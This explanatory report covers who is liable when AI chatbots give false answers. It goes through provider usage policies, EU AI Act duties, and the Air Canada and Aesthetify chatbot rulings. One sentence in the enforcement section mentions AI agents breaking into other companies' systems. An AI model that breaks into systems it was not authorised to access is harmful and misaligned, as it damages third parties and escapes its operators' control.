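The other eight mainly concern decisions about people's credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits and legal status. The finance entry doesn't seem to cover a chatbot that advises someone on which mortgage to choose, because a mortgage isn't an investment product. The credit entry doesn't cover the borrower's choice either, only the lender's decision.

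These rules apply to more than consumer products. ConductAtlas describes an earlier Anthropic clause that required professional review before a business gave AI-generated advice to "end consumers". The current rules apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, including an employer that ranks job applicants with software the applicants never see. They still exempt internal research and drafting that isn't the advice someone receives. A law firm may have Claude summarise cases for its lawyers without formally reviewing each summary, but it must review the advice it sends to a client.

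Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications, but Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) reports that the update also removed journalism from the list of high-risk uses. Publishers still have a contractual duty to evaluate generated news, but the high-risk rules no longer require a qualified person to read each article before it is published.

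Anthropic's definition of review requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, plus a licence if the law requires one for that activity, and "remains responsible for the accuracy" of what goes out. The person affected must also be told clearly that AI was involved.

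An automatic groundedness check therefore can't satisfy the rule, because a qualified person has to do the review. Reading a sample of answers afterwards can't satisfy it either, because the review has to come first. However, Anthropic sets no minimum review time and doesn't ask the builder to keep a record of the review. A doctor who approves an answer every ten seconds is probably not reviewing meaningfully, but an outsider would find that hard to prove.

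Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A mistaken approval costs the insurer or agency money but doesn't harm the applicant. Partial payment of a claim doesn't qualify for the waiver.

OpenAI's rule depends on whether the advice requires a licence. Its October 2025 policy, quoted in the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The 2026 version prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others without that involvement. The new wording is aimed more clearly at builders and less at someone who asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms.

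OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement". It could mean that a doctor approves every answer, or only that a doctor helped to write the instructions and reads a sample of the answers each week. Countries and professions also differ in what requires a licence, so a builder could need a professional for an answer in one country but not for the same answer in another.

OpenAI's second rule covers "high-stakes actions" in areas such as medicine, law, credit, insurance, housing and employment. Builders must include human review if they automate steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI doesn't require the reviewer to hold a licence and doesn't define what the review must involve.

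### The terms applied to the returns chatbot

If the software firm uses Claude, the shop's chatbot must tell customers they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each session or in the chat window. The firm doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model. It must also warn users to check factual statements independently, but Anthropic doesn't prescribe where or how, so a line in small print below the chat box might satisfy the requirement without changing anyone's behavior.

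Anthropic's high-risk rules probably don't apply, because they exempt cases where the model applies a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". The customer asked whether she could return a sofa after 40 days, and comparing 40 days with a returns period fits that exemption. The question is closer than it looks, though, because the reply told her what she was entitled to under her contract with the shop, which, read literally, is advice to an individual on her legal rights.

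If she asked instead whether the law entitled her to a refund because the frame had cracked, the chatbot would have to apply consumer law to her circumstances, which comes much closer to legal advice. The safest design would show a fixed reply or pass the question to a suitably trained person. OpenAI's licensing rule would be less likely to apply, because a shop generally doesn't need a licence to tell a customer whether it will take back a sofa.

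Anthropic also bars its customers from spreading "deceptive or misleading information" about an organisation or about procedures. A false returns period is misleading information about the shop's procedures, so on a literal reading every such mistake breaks the policy. But the rule appears under the heading "Do Not Create or Spread Disinformation", among bans on conspiracy stories and impersonation. It seems intended for people who set out to mislead rather than for a shop that makes a mistake because of an old web page.

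That leaves the general duty to evaluate outputs. Neither provider tells the firm how many questions to test, what error rate to accept or whether to run a groundedness check. The firm could run the 300-question test described earlier or try only five questions. Either would be an evaluation, and the contract gives little basis for deciding whether it was enough.

### The terms applied to a medical advice app

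Suppose a small company uses Claude to build an app that answers questions about medicines, and a man who takes a blood thinner asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. A useful answer has to advise him on his own treatment, so this use falls within the medical high-risk area of Anthropic's usage policy. A qualified person must review the reply before he sees it, and the app must tell him that AI was used.

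At three minutes per reply, reviewing 10,000 replies a year would take 500 hours. A clinic could build that time into its working day, but an app that promises answers in seconds can't wait for a review. The rule therefore effectively prohibits such apps from giving personal medical advice.

Suppose the man instead asks a general question, such as "Do blood thinners and ibuprofen mix?" Anthropic's review requirement exempts general information that doesn't apply to a person's circumstances, so nobody has to review the answer. If the model wrongly replies that the two are safe together, he could be harmed in the same way. Because the requirement depends on how personal the answer is, a builder who relied on it alone would leave many dangerous factual errors unchecked. The builder still has a general duty to evaluate outputs, including these, but can choose how to do it.

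If the app runs on an OpenAI model, a licensed professional must be appropriately involved wherever the advice requires a licence, and the app may not present itself as a doctor. OpenAI also states in its service terms that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. This statement doesn't ban medical products, since the same clause makes customers responsible for obeying the law when they use the services in healthcare. But it would make it harder for the builder to argue later that OpenAI sold them a model fit for medical advice.

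OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT to healthcare organisations. In its terms, it tells them always to verify the information and not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output when making decisions about a patient. Three days after updating those terms, OpenAI published *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, which promoted "improved clinical answers". That claim is compatible with the terms, because a better answer can still need checking. But as the answers improve, busy doctors will find it harder to treat each one as possibly wrong.

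If the builder skips the required review, either provider can suspend the builder's access. Breaching Anthropic's policy also requires the builder to indemnify Anthropic. If the man were harmed and sued Anthropic, the builder would have to defend the company and pay any damages a court awarded, without a cap. An OpenAI customer would owe a similar indemnity even if it had followed every rule, because the claim would concern its application.

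### How far the terms reach

A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. The man with the bad back never accepted the provider's liability cap, so the cap doesn't limit what he can claim. Courts decide separately whether he can claim from the provider at all and what effect an on-screen warning has. He usually can't enforce the review rule either, even though it exists to protect people like him. Only the provider can suspend the builder's account, and it owes him no contractual duty to do so.

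Consumer law gives the builder little help. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers, so it could defeat an unfair disclaimer in the shop's terms of sale, but it doesn't cover a contract between the software firm and its provider. Courts in some countries, such as Germany, can also strike out unfair standard terms between businesses. But Anthropic's European customers agree to Irish law and to a single arbitrator in Dublin, so a German firm might have to make its argument there. OpenAI also requires arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so a builder that defeated one of these clauses might leave no public ruling for other builders to use.

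Open-weight licences give the provider even less influence over how builders check answers. The Apache and MIT licences contain no rules about medical advice, human review or warnings to users. Under the Apache licence, a builder that promises its customers accurate answers does so at its own risk and must protect the model's developers from any resulting claims.

Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 included a usage policy that barred unlicensed legal, medical and financial practice and required builders to disclose known dangers to users. But when a builder runs a downloaded model on its own machines, Meta can't see the conversations and has no account to suspend. It could end the licence and sue if it learned of a breach. A builder who finds Anthropic's review rule too expensive can also switch to a model without such a rule, and the product's users will probably not notice.

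There is no well-known case of a provider cutting off a business customer just for having a product that gave false answers, even where the provider can see the traffic. Warnings and suspensions are usually private, so some may have gone unreported. The enforcement that providers publicise concerns deliberate misuse. Anthropic based its 2026 changes partly on misuse it had observed in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. It also invites people to report inaccurate outputs, by email or with a button in its products. But the shop's chatbot doesn't have to name Anthropic, so the sofa customer may not know where to complain.

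Monitoring for false answers would also be much harder than monitoring for misuse. A request to design a weapon looks suspicious on its own, but a false answer such as "Yes, you have 60 days" looks like any other reply from a shop.

### The providers' case

Providers have a good reason to leave the evaluation to builders. They sell the same model for quizzes, furniture returns and hospital records, and an error rate that is acceptable in one would be reckless in another. They receive the passages that the firm's software sends with each question, but they can't tell from those passages that the shop changed its policy in March. Business customers also don't want providers to inspect their content more closely. OpenAI promises to use that content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Anthropic treats it as the customer's confidential information.

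The law firm Baker Donelson described OpenAI's 2025 changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability for its output. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the disclaimers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way to shift that burden to others. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told the outlet that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine isn't their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser. That expectation is fair for someone chatting with a general assistant, but less so for someone using a product that a company built and advertised to answer medical questions.

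The argument from ignorance is also weaker for a product's purpose than for its documents, because a provider can ask a builder what it is making. OpenAI used to do this. Its list of past policy changes shows that developers needed approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until that November. OpenAI then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. It still requires advance approval for national security work and for services that resell direct access to its models. A medical advice app built on one of those models needs no such approval, so OpenAI may first hear of the app after it has given someone a wrong answer.

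## What does the EU AI Act require of each party?

For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the EU AI Act requires that customers know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't require anyone to make the answers accurate. The Act's accuracy rule covers only products it classes as high-risk and won't apply before December 2027. The model provider mainly has to document its model and share part of that documentation with builders.

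The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. The EU amended it in July 2026 with a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the consolidated text of 27 July includes the changes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended articles.

The Act regulates models and finished products separately. A company that trains a model and offers it in the EU is the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, the Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and be built into many products. A company that offers a finished product under its own name is the provider of an *AI system*. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives an example of a system provider, a company that builds a customer-facing chatbot on someone else's model and sells it under its own brand.

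The system provider would usually be the furniture shop's software firm. But the definition also covers a company that has a system developed by someone else and puts it into service under its own name. If the shop commissions the chatbot and presents it as its own assistant, the shop may be the provider, even though it employs no programmers. The two companies should work out which of them is the system provider before launch, because most of the duties fall on that company.

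### What the model provider must document

Article 53 requires the model provider to keep two sets of documents. The first covers how the provider trained and tested the model, including "the results of its evaluation". The provider hands it over only if the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority asks for it.

The second set is for builders. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, it must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the 11 items listed in *Annex XII*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy:

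- the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system it can go into
- the usage policies
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how the model works with outside hardware and software
- the relevant software versions
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the types and format of inputs and outputs
- the licence
- the technical means needed to build the model into a product
- the maximum size of inputs and outputs
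- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider prepared it

The list doesn't include an error rate or test results, so the software firm would learn the maximum length of document the model can read, but not how often the model misreads one.

| Information | Authorities, on request | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, usage policies, architecture, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | In detail, including how much there was and how the provider selected it | Type, origin and preparation |
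| Training methods, computing power, energy use | Yes | Not listed |
| Evaluation results | Yes, with a detailed account of the methods for the most capable models | Not listed |
| Rate of false answers | Not listed separately | Not listed |

The list is only a minimum, however, and the provider must also meet the "good understanding" requirement. Suppose a provider's own tests show that its model invents a missing figure in one in five answers. A builder could argue that nobody has a good understanding of the model's limitations without knowing this. The provider could reply that a general warning about mistakes is enough, or that the detailed results are a trade secret, which Article 53 protects. The builder's argument seems stronger for a fault that large, but there is no public ruling on this.

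The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its documentation form has fields for the model's properties, distribution, use, training process, data, computing power and energy, and marks which fields are for builders. It has no field for how often the model gives false answers.

A provider that signs the Code also agrees to answer a builder's request for further information, normally within 14 days, if the builder needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The software firm could therefore ask how often the model contradicts a supplied document and how the provider measured this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused.

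A builder that gets no useful answer from the model provider can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for such companies. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provision and explain why the builder thinks the provider broke it. A small firm may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

### Open-weight models and systemic risk

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare either set of documents. To qualify, it must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission adds that the provider may not charge for this access. Models under the Apache and MIT licences could qualify. Llama 4 probably doesn't, because Meta's licence restricts what people may do with the model.

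The reasoning is that an open model is already transparent, which is only partly true for factual accuracy. The software firm can download the model and test it freely, but it can't tell from the parameters alone how often the model is wrong, and it has no right under Article 53 to the provider's own test results.

The exemption doesn't cover models with *systemic risk*, which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

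These extra duties could apply to false answers in extreme cases. The Act's introductory recitals list the spread of "false" content as a possible systemic risk. A *serious incident* includes a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to someone's health. If a medicines app told a man that ibuprofen was safe with his blood thinner and he died, the provider of a systemic-risk model might have to report it.

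But a systemic risk must be large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess four risks in every case: cyberattacks, loss of control over the AI, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Misstating a shop's returns period is far less serious than any of these. A regulator would probably treat even 100,000 such mistakes in different shops as individual consumer complaints rather than a systemic risk.

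### When a builder becomes a model provider

A builder sometimes trains a rented or downloaded model further, for example on past conversations with customers. If the change is big enough, the builder becomes the provider of a new model and takes on the documentation duties.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a builder that trains an existing model further becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the further training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the builder doesn't know the original figure, it can use a third of the threshold at which the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, or a third of the systemic-risk threshold for the most capable models.

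Few builders will come close to that threshold. The computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so if a provider trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a builder would have to retrain the whole model on more than 5 trillion. The shop's documents and old chats might come to 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of that amount. Writing instructions or connecting a document search involves no training.

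A builder that changes a model enough to count as a provider under the Act has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The European Commission says this limit is meant to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

The rule of thumb measures computing power, which is a poor guide to accuracy. A firm could fine-tune a model on badly chosen examples that make it guess far more often, and still remain well below the threshold. The original provider's documents would then describe a model that behaves quite differently from the one in the product.

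### The returns chatbot under the Act

Article 50 requires the system provider to design the chatbot so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice must appear from the start of the first interaction, and companies should read the exception narrowly. A line above the first message, such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant", should be enough.

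The Commission expects this notice to help people "calibrate their trust in the content". It would have done little for the woman with the sofa, because she would have found the same 60 days on the shop's own website.

The system provider must also mark generated text in a form that other software can detect. Products already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The software firm may need the model provider's help, because building a mark into the model's output is easier than adding one later. The mark identifies the text as AI-generated but does not indicate whether it is true.

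Checking the facts changes what the Act requires in one situation. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission's description of this review includes fact-checking and explicitly excludes a spell-check alone. A returns policy is very unlikely to be a matter of public interest, but a notice that a wardrobe can fall on children might be. The shop could still publish that notice without checking it if it added the label.

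It is therefore fair to say that the Act demands disclosure for an ordinary customer-service chatbot but sets no accuracy standard for anyone. Three other provisions come close to one:

- Article 53 obliges the model provider to inform builders about the model's limitations, but not to reduce them.
- Article 4 requires the shop and the software firm to support their staff's understanding of AI. That may help employees to notice mistakes, but it sets no standard for the chatbot.
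- Article 95 encourages companies to apply the high-risk requirements, including the one on accuracy, to other products voluntarily. There would be no need for this if the accuracy rule already covered those products.

The sofa customer may complain to a national authority that someone has broken the Act. She would have a case if the chatbot had posed as a human employee, but not because it told her 60 days. A Munich court has also taken the view that the Act gives victims no claim of this kind.

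The Act expressly leaves consumer protection law in place, so a shop that misinforms its customers can be liable even if it complies with the Act. The Product Liability Directive also applies, with its own rules on defective software.

The chatbot could also become high-risk if the shop gave it more to do. Suppose the shop starts letting customers pay for sofas in monthly instalments. If the chatbot only explains how the instalments work, its classification doesn't change. If it asks customers about their income and assesses whether they can afford the payments, it is evaluating their creditworthiness, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

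### A credit-scoring product under the Act

Suppose another software firm builds a product for a bank. A language model reads loan applications and bank statements, extracts each applicant's income and missed payments, and helps produce a credit score. If the model reads a salary of 3,200 euros as 2,300, the bank may turn down someone who could repay the loan.

*Article 15*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the firm to design a high-risk system so that it achieves "an appropriate level of accuracy" and performs consistently throughout its life. The instructions the firm gives the bank must state that level and how the firm measured it. The firm has these duties as provider of the finished system, even if the model comes from another company.

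The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level of accuracy. Under the Act, the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so for now the firm has much freedom to choose what it measures. It could report how well the scores predict who repays and leave out how often the model misreads a statement, though the two can differ widely. If the bank handles 50,000 applications a year and the model misreads 1% of them, 500 people get a score based on a false fact, but the predictions overall might not be noticeably worse.

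The firm can't easily work out an error rate without knowing how the model behaves and when the provider changes it. Article 25 therefore requires the firm and its model provider to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. This requirement goes much further than Annex XII, because a firm that has to declare its accuracy can argue that it needs the provider's test results.

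Suppliers of open-source tools don't need such an agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A provider that puts such a model online for anyone to download would apparently need a written agreement with a credit-scoring firm that uses it, even if the provider has never heard of the firm. How this would work in practice is unclear.

If the bank uses a general AI assistant to score applicants instead of going through the software firm, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company behind the assistant must then help the bank, which includes telling it about "known limitations and failure modes". But that company can avoid this duty by clearly stating, for instance in its terms, that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank could then have all of the provider's duties and no right to this help.

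As deployer, the bank must monitor how the system works, keep the logs for at least six months, and assign people with the necessary competence and authority to oversee it. Before first using the system, the bank must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. If it turns an applicant down, it must explain on request what part the system played, which gives the applicant a chance to spot the wrong salary.

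| | Returns chatbot | Credit-scoring product, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model and its limitations | The same, plus a written agreement with the builder |
| System provider (usually the builder) | Disclose the AI and mark its text | Achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy, among other duties |
| Deployer | Support staff's understanding of AI | The same, plus human oversight, monitoring, logs, a rights assessment and explanations |
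| Accuracy standard | None | "Appropriate", with no figure |

Until December 2027, the providers' usage policies, which already call for human review, require more of a credit-scoring firm than the Act's high-risk rules do. Some products will stay outside those rules even after that date. A private bank that starts using a system before then has to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. The Act doesn't make clear whether replacing the language model with a newer one counts as such a change.

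### Dates, fines and enforcement

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and a year later for AI in regulated products such as toys. The Omnibus postponed both dates, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure for chatbots, marking of text from new products, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
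| 2 December 2026 | Marking of text from products that were on the market before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Documentation duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Accuracy rule and supplier agreements for uses such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the limit would be 600 million euros. The same limits apply to companies that break the disclosure rule, the accuracy rule or the rule on supplier agreements, except that for small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If the shop's software firm has a turnover of 2 million euros, it could be fined at most 60,000 euros for hiding that its chatbot is AI.

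National authorities supervise most finished products. The AI Office supervises a product instead when the same company provides both the model and the product, or when the product is part of a very large platform or search engine. It would therefore be responsible for Google's AI Overviews but not for the furniture shop's chatbot. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would act as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

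The AI Office has moved faster, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions to more than 30 providers, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency.

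In September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He also mentioned the power to recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no sign yet of a fine, or of an investigation into false answers.

### The Commission's reasons and the critics' replies

The European Commission regulates AI mainly according to how much harm a use can do. It says the detailed requirements for high-risk systems are meant to make them "safe, transparent, and reliable". A wrong credit score can lose someone a home, which is worse than paying to hire a van because of a wrong answer about a sofa. Only the builder and the deployer know how a model will be used, so the Act applies the accuracy duty to the finished product and requires the model provider to supply information.

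The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A firm that doesn't know how to measure an "appropriate" level of accuracy would struggle to declare one. But people who apply for a loan in the meantime have to do without the protection. More than a hundred civil society groups had criticised the wider Omnibus package in 2025 as a rollback of digital rights.

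A more basic objection is that the risk categories miss cumulative harm. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that many small, plausible errors, which they call "careless speech", can gradually damage public knowledge even if no single one does much harm. They find only limited duties of truthfulness in EU law and propose a legal duty on model providers to reduce careless speech.

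Such a duty would help with answers that draw on what a model learned in training, but it would do little to fix answers based on the furniture shop's old returns page. The shop's software firm would benefit more from a right to see the provider's test results.

The Commission's approach also works less well when a dangerous product avoids the high-risk category. The Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what its provider writes in the instructions and advertising. A medicines app that counts as a medical device can be high-risk. An app that offers only "general health information" may not be, even if people use it to decide which pills to take. It would then need little more than the notice on the returns chatbot.

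## Who pays when a company's own chatbot misinforms a customer?

The company that put the chatbot on its website lost in both of the best-known rulings so far. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, and in May 2026 a German court barred a beauty clinic from repeating its chatbot's false claims about its doctors. Both companies argued that the chatbot's statements weren't their own. The tribunal applied ordinary negligence law and the German court applied the law on misleading advertising, so neither needed a special rule about AI.

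### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced "bereavement fares" after a death in the immediate family. According to its chatbot, a passenger who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page that excluded requests made after the journey. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket, then another for the return flight, and applied for the discount on 17 November. The following February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

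Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case on paper. Its member Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the complaint as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. Moffatt had to show that each of five elements was more likely than not:

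1. **Duty of care.** The airline owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling a service and Moffatt was a customer.
2. **A false or misleading statement.** The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page.
3. **Negligence.** The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
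5. **Loss caused by relying on it.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

The airline's best-known defence was that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but Rivers used it to summarize the airline's argument. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat window.

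The defence would have been weak even if a person had typed the reply, because companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers at work. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, noted that the airline had drawn its argument from employment law, not from the safety or performance of a product.

The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. Finally, the airline relied on its *tariff*, the document with its conditions of carriage, but Rivers rejected that defence because the airline hadn't submitted the relevant pages.

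A company that did produce its terms might therefore do better. But in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, sent to a mailing list for academic lawyers, the English barrister Hoyle (2024) suggested that English law would offer at least two ways to attack such a term.

Moffatt had paid 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars for the two flights. An airline agent had said by phone that the bereavement fare was about 380 dollars each way. The airline gave no other figure, so Rivers assumed it had none that would help its case. Rivers added taxes and charges to the reduced fares and awarded 650.88 dollars in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees, a total of 812.02.

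The damages should have been 670.88 dollars, 20 dollars more than awarded, because the decision contains two addition errors of 10 dollars each, both in the airline's favour. The tickets cost 1,640.36 dollars together, not 1,630.36, and the first flight would have cost 464.23 dollars at the reduced fare, not 474.23.

### What the tribunal didn't know about the chatbot

Nobody established that the chatbot in Moffatt's case used a language model, although the case is often described as a ruling on AI hallucination. Rivers noted that the airline had not said what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt used the chatbot on 11 November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply had a built-in link and emphasised words, so it may well have been fixed text that an employee wrote and nobody corrected. If so, the error was more like the one on the furniture shop's old returns page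 than something a model made up.

This matters most for the third element, a lack of reasonable care. Rivers dealt with it in a single paragraph, mainly explaining why customers shouldn't have to double-check. Rivers didn't discuss how the airline had tested the chatbot, because it had offered no evidence of any testing. The decision therefore gives little guidance to a company that can show test results, logs and a groundedness check but whose chatbot still gave a wrong answer.

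The decision also has little formal authority, because the tribunal's rulings don't bind courts or even other members of the tribunal. In a message to the same mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Allan (2024), a law lecturer in New Zealand, suggested that the airline hadn't thought it necessary to develop its arguments before such a low-level body. Allan said it could have based an argument on English rulings that Google wasn't responsible for search results it produced without human intervention.

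It is also unclear how hard the airline tried to settle, as the technology lawyer Barry Sookman pointed out in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*. The decision does mention a $200 coupon, which the airline said it had provided as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt said they had not accepted it, and the airline couldn't show otherwise, so Rivers didn't deduct it.

Under the decision, damages are meant to put the customer in the position she would have been in without the false statement. The woman with the sofa asked on day 40, after the shop's 30-day return period had ended. A correct answer would have saved her the cost of the van but wouldn't have given her the right to return the sofa, so the shop would owe her only for the van.

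Suppose instead that she had asked on day 20, read "60 days", and waited until day 40. The false answer would then have cost her a refund, and her claim would be for most of the sofa's price, even though the chatbot's reply was the same.

### The Aesthetify case

Aesthetify is a German company that offers beauty treatments such as Botox injections. Its two managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", are doctors but not specialists. In Germany, a specialist (*Facharzt*) is a doctor who has completed recognised further training and passed an exam.

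On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about the two men's qualifications. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery in the first answer, in aesthetic medicine in the second, and in aesthetic treatments in the third. The first is a real specialty, but neither man had trained in it, and the other two specialist titles don't exist. It ended each answer by asking whether the visitor would like to make an appointment.

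A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent the company a formal warning. The company switched the chatbot off, had it changed, and admitted the errors, which it called a "regrettable technical oversight". But it refused to pay the association's standard fee of 260 euros or sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. The association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for it on every point on 12 May 2026 (case number 4 UKl 3/25), in a judgment the association later published. The case started in that court because German law sends this type of consumer case directly to a higher regional court, as the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains.

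Unlike Air Canada, the clinic described how its chatbot worked. It said a contractor, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's web pages and frequently asked questions. The association said it couldn't confirm this, but both sides agreed that those texts contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications.

At some point the website had also advertised the real specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic, some of whom had since left. The model may have transferred those titles to the directors, much as the system that Leung and colleagues tested mixed up facts about two people. The court didn't look into this, because it considered the clinic responsible whatever the cause. Here the sources were correct and the answer was false, which is the reverse of the furniture shop's problem. A groundedness check might have caught the clinic's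 error, because no page supported the chatbot's claims about the two directors.

### Why the answers were the clinic's own acts

German law on unfair competition prohibits misleading "commercial acts", which it defines as conduct by a person that is directly connected with selling something. The clinic argued that the chatbot's statements were not its conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and no human had decided to make them.

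The judges replied that a company can act through software. They relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a website that generated contracts from customers' answers. That program also worked without a human decision in each case, but the Federal Court treated its contracts as acts of the company behind it.

The Hamm judges acknowledged that the comparison isn't perfect. The contract program assembled passages that people had written in advance, whereas a language model can produce a sentence that nobody wrote or approved. The judges thought this difference unimportant because the clinic had decided to use the chatbot, set its field of activity, and had decisive influence over how it communicated with visitors. They considered the chatbot only a technical means of talking to potential patients.

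For the same reason, the judges rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. German law has milder rules for a business that merely gives others the opportunity to break the law, such as the operator of an online marketplace. The operator must take reasonable steps to limit the danger, but it isn't automatically responsible for every misleading offer on its site. The clinic asked for the same treatment, arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the false answers. The judges held that these rules didn't apply because there was no other person for the clinic to supervise.

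The clinic also cited a 2013 decision of the Federal Court on the search terms that Google suggests as people type. Under that decision, a search engine was liable for suggestions that harmed someone's reputation only if it had breached a duty to check. The Hamm judges replied that the decision concerned a form of liability that no longer applies in unfair competition law. The decision may still matter in disputes over reputation, so a company can't assume that every German court will apply the same rule.

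It is unclear how the test of influence applies to off-the-shelf products. A small shop that bought a finished chatbot and had no access to its instructions would have far less influence over individual answers than the clinic, which could order specific changes from its contractor. But the shop would still choose to put the chatbot on its website and could remove it, and a court might well find that sufficient influence.

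### The contractor and the repair

The judges also concluded that the clinic would have lost even if the milder rules had applied, because it could and should have prevented the false answers before launch. The result didn't depend on this reasoning, but it comes closest to explaining what a company ought to check.

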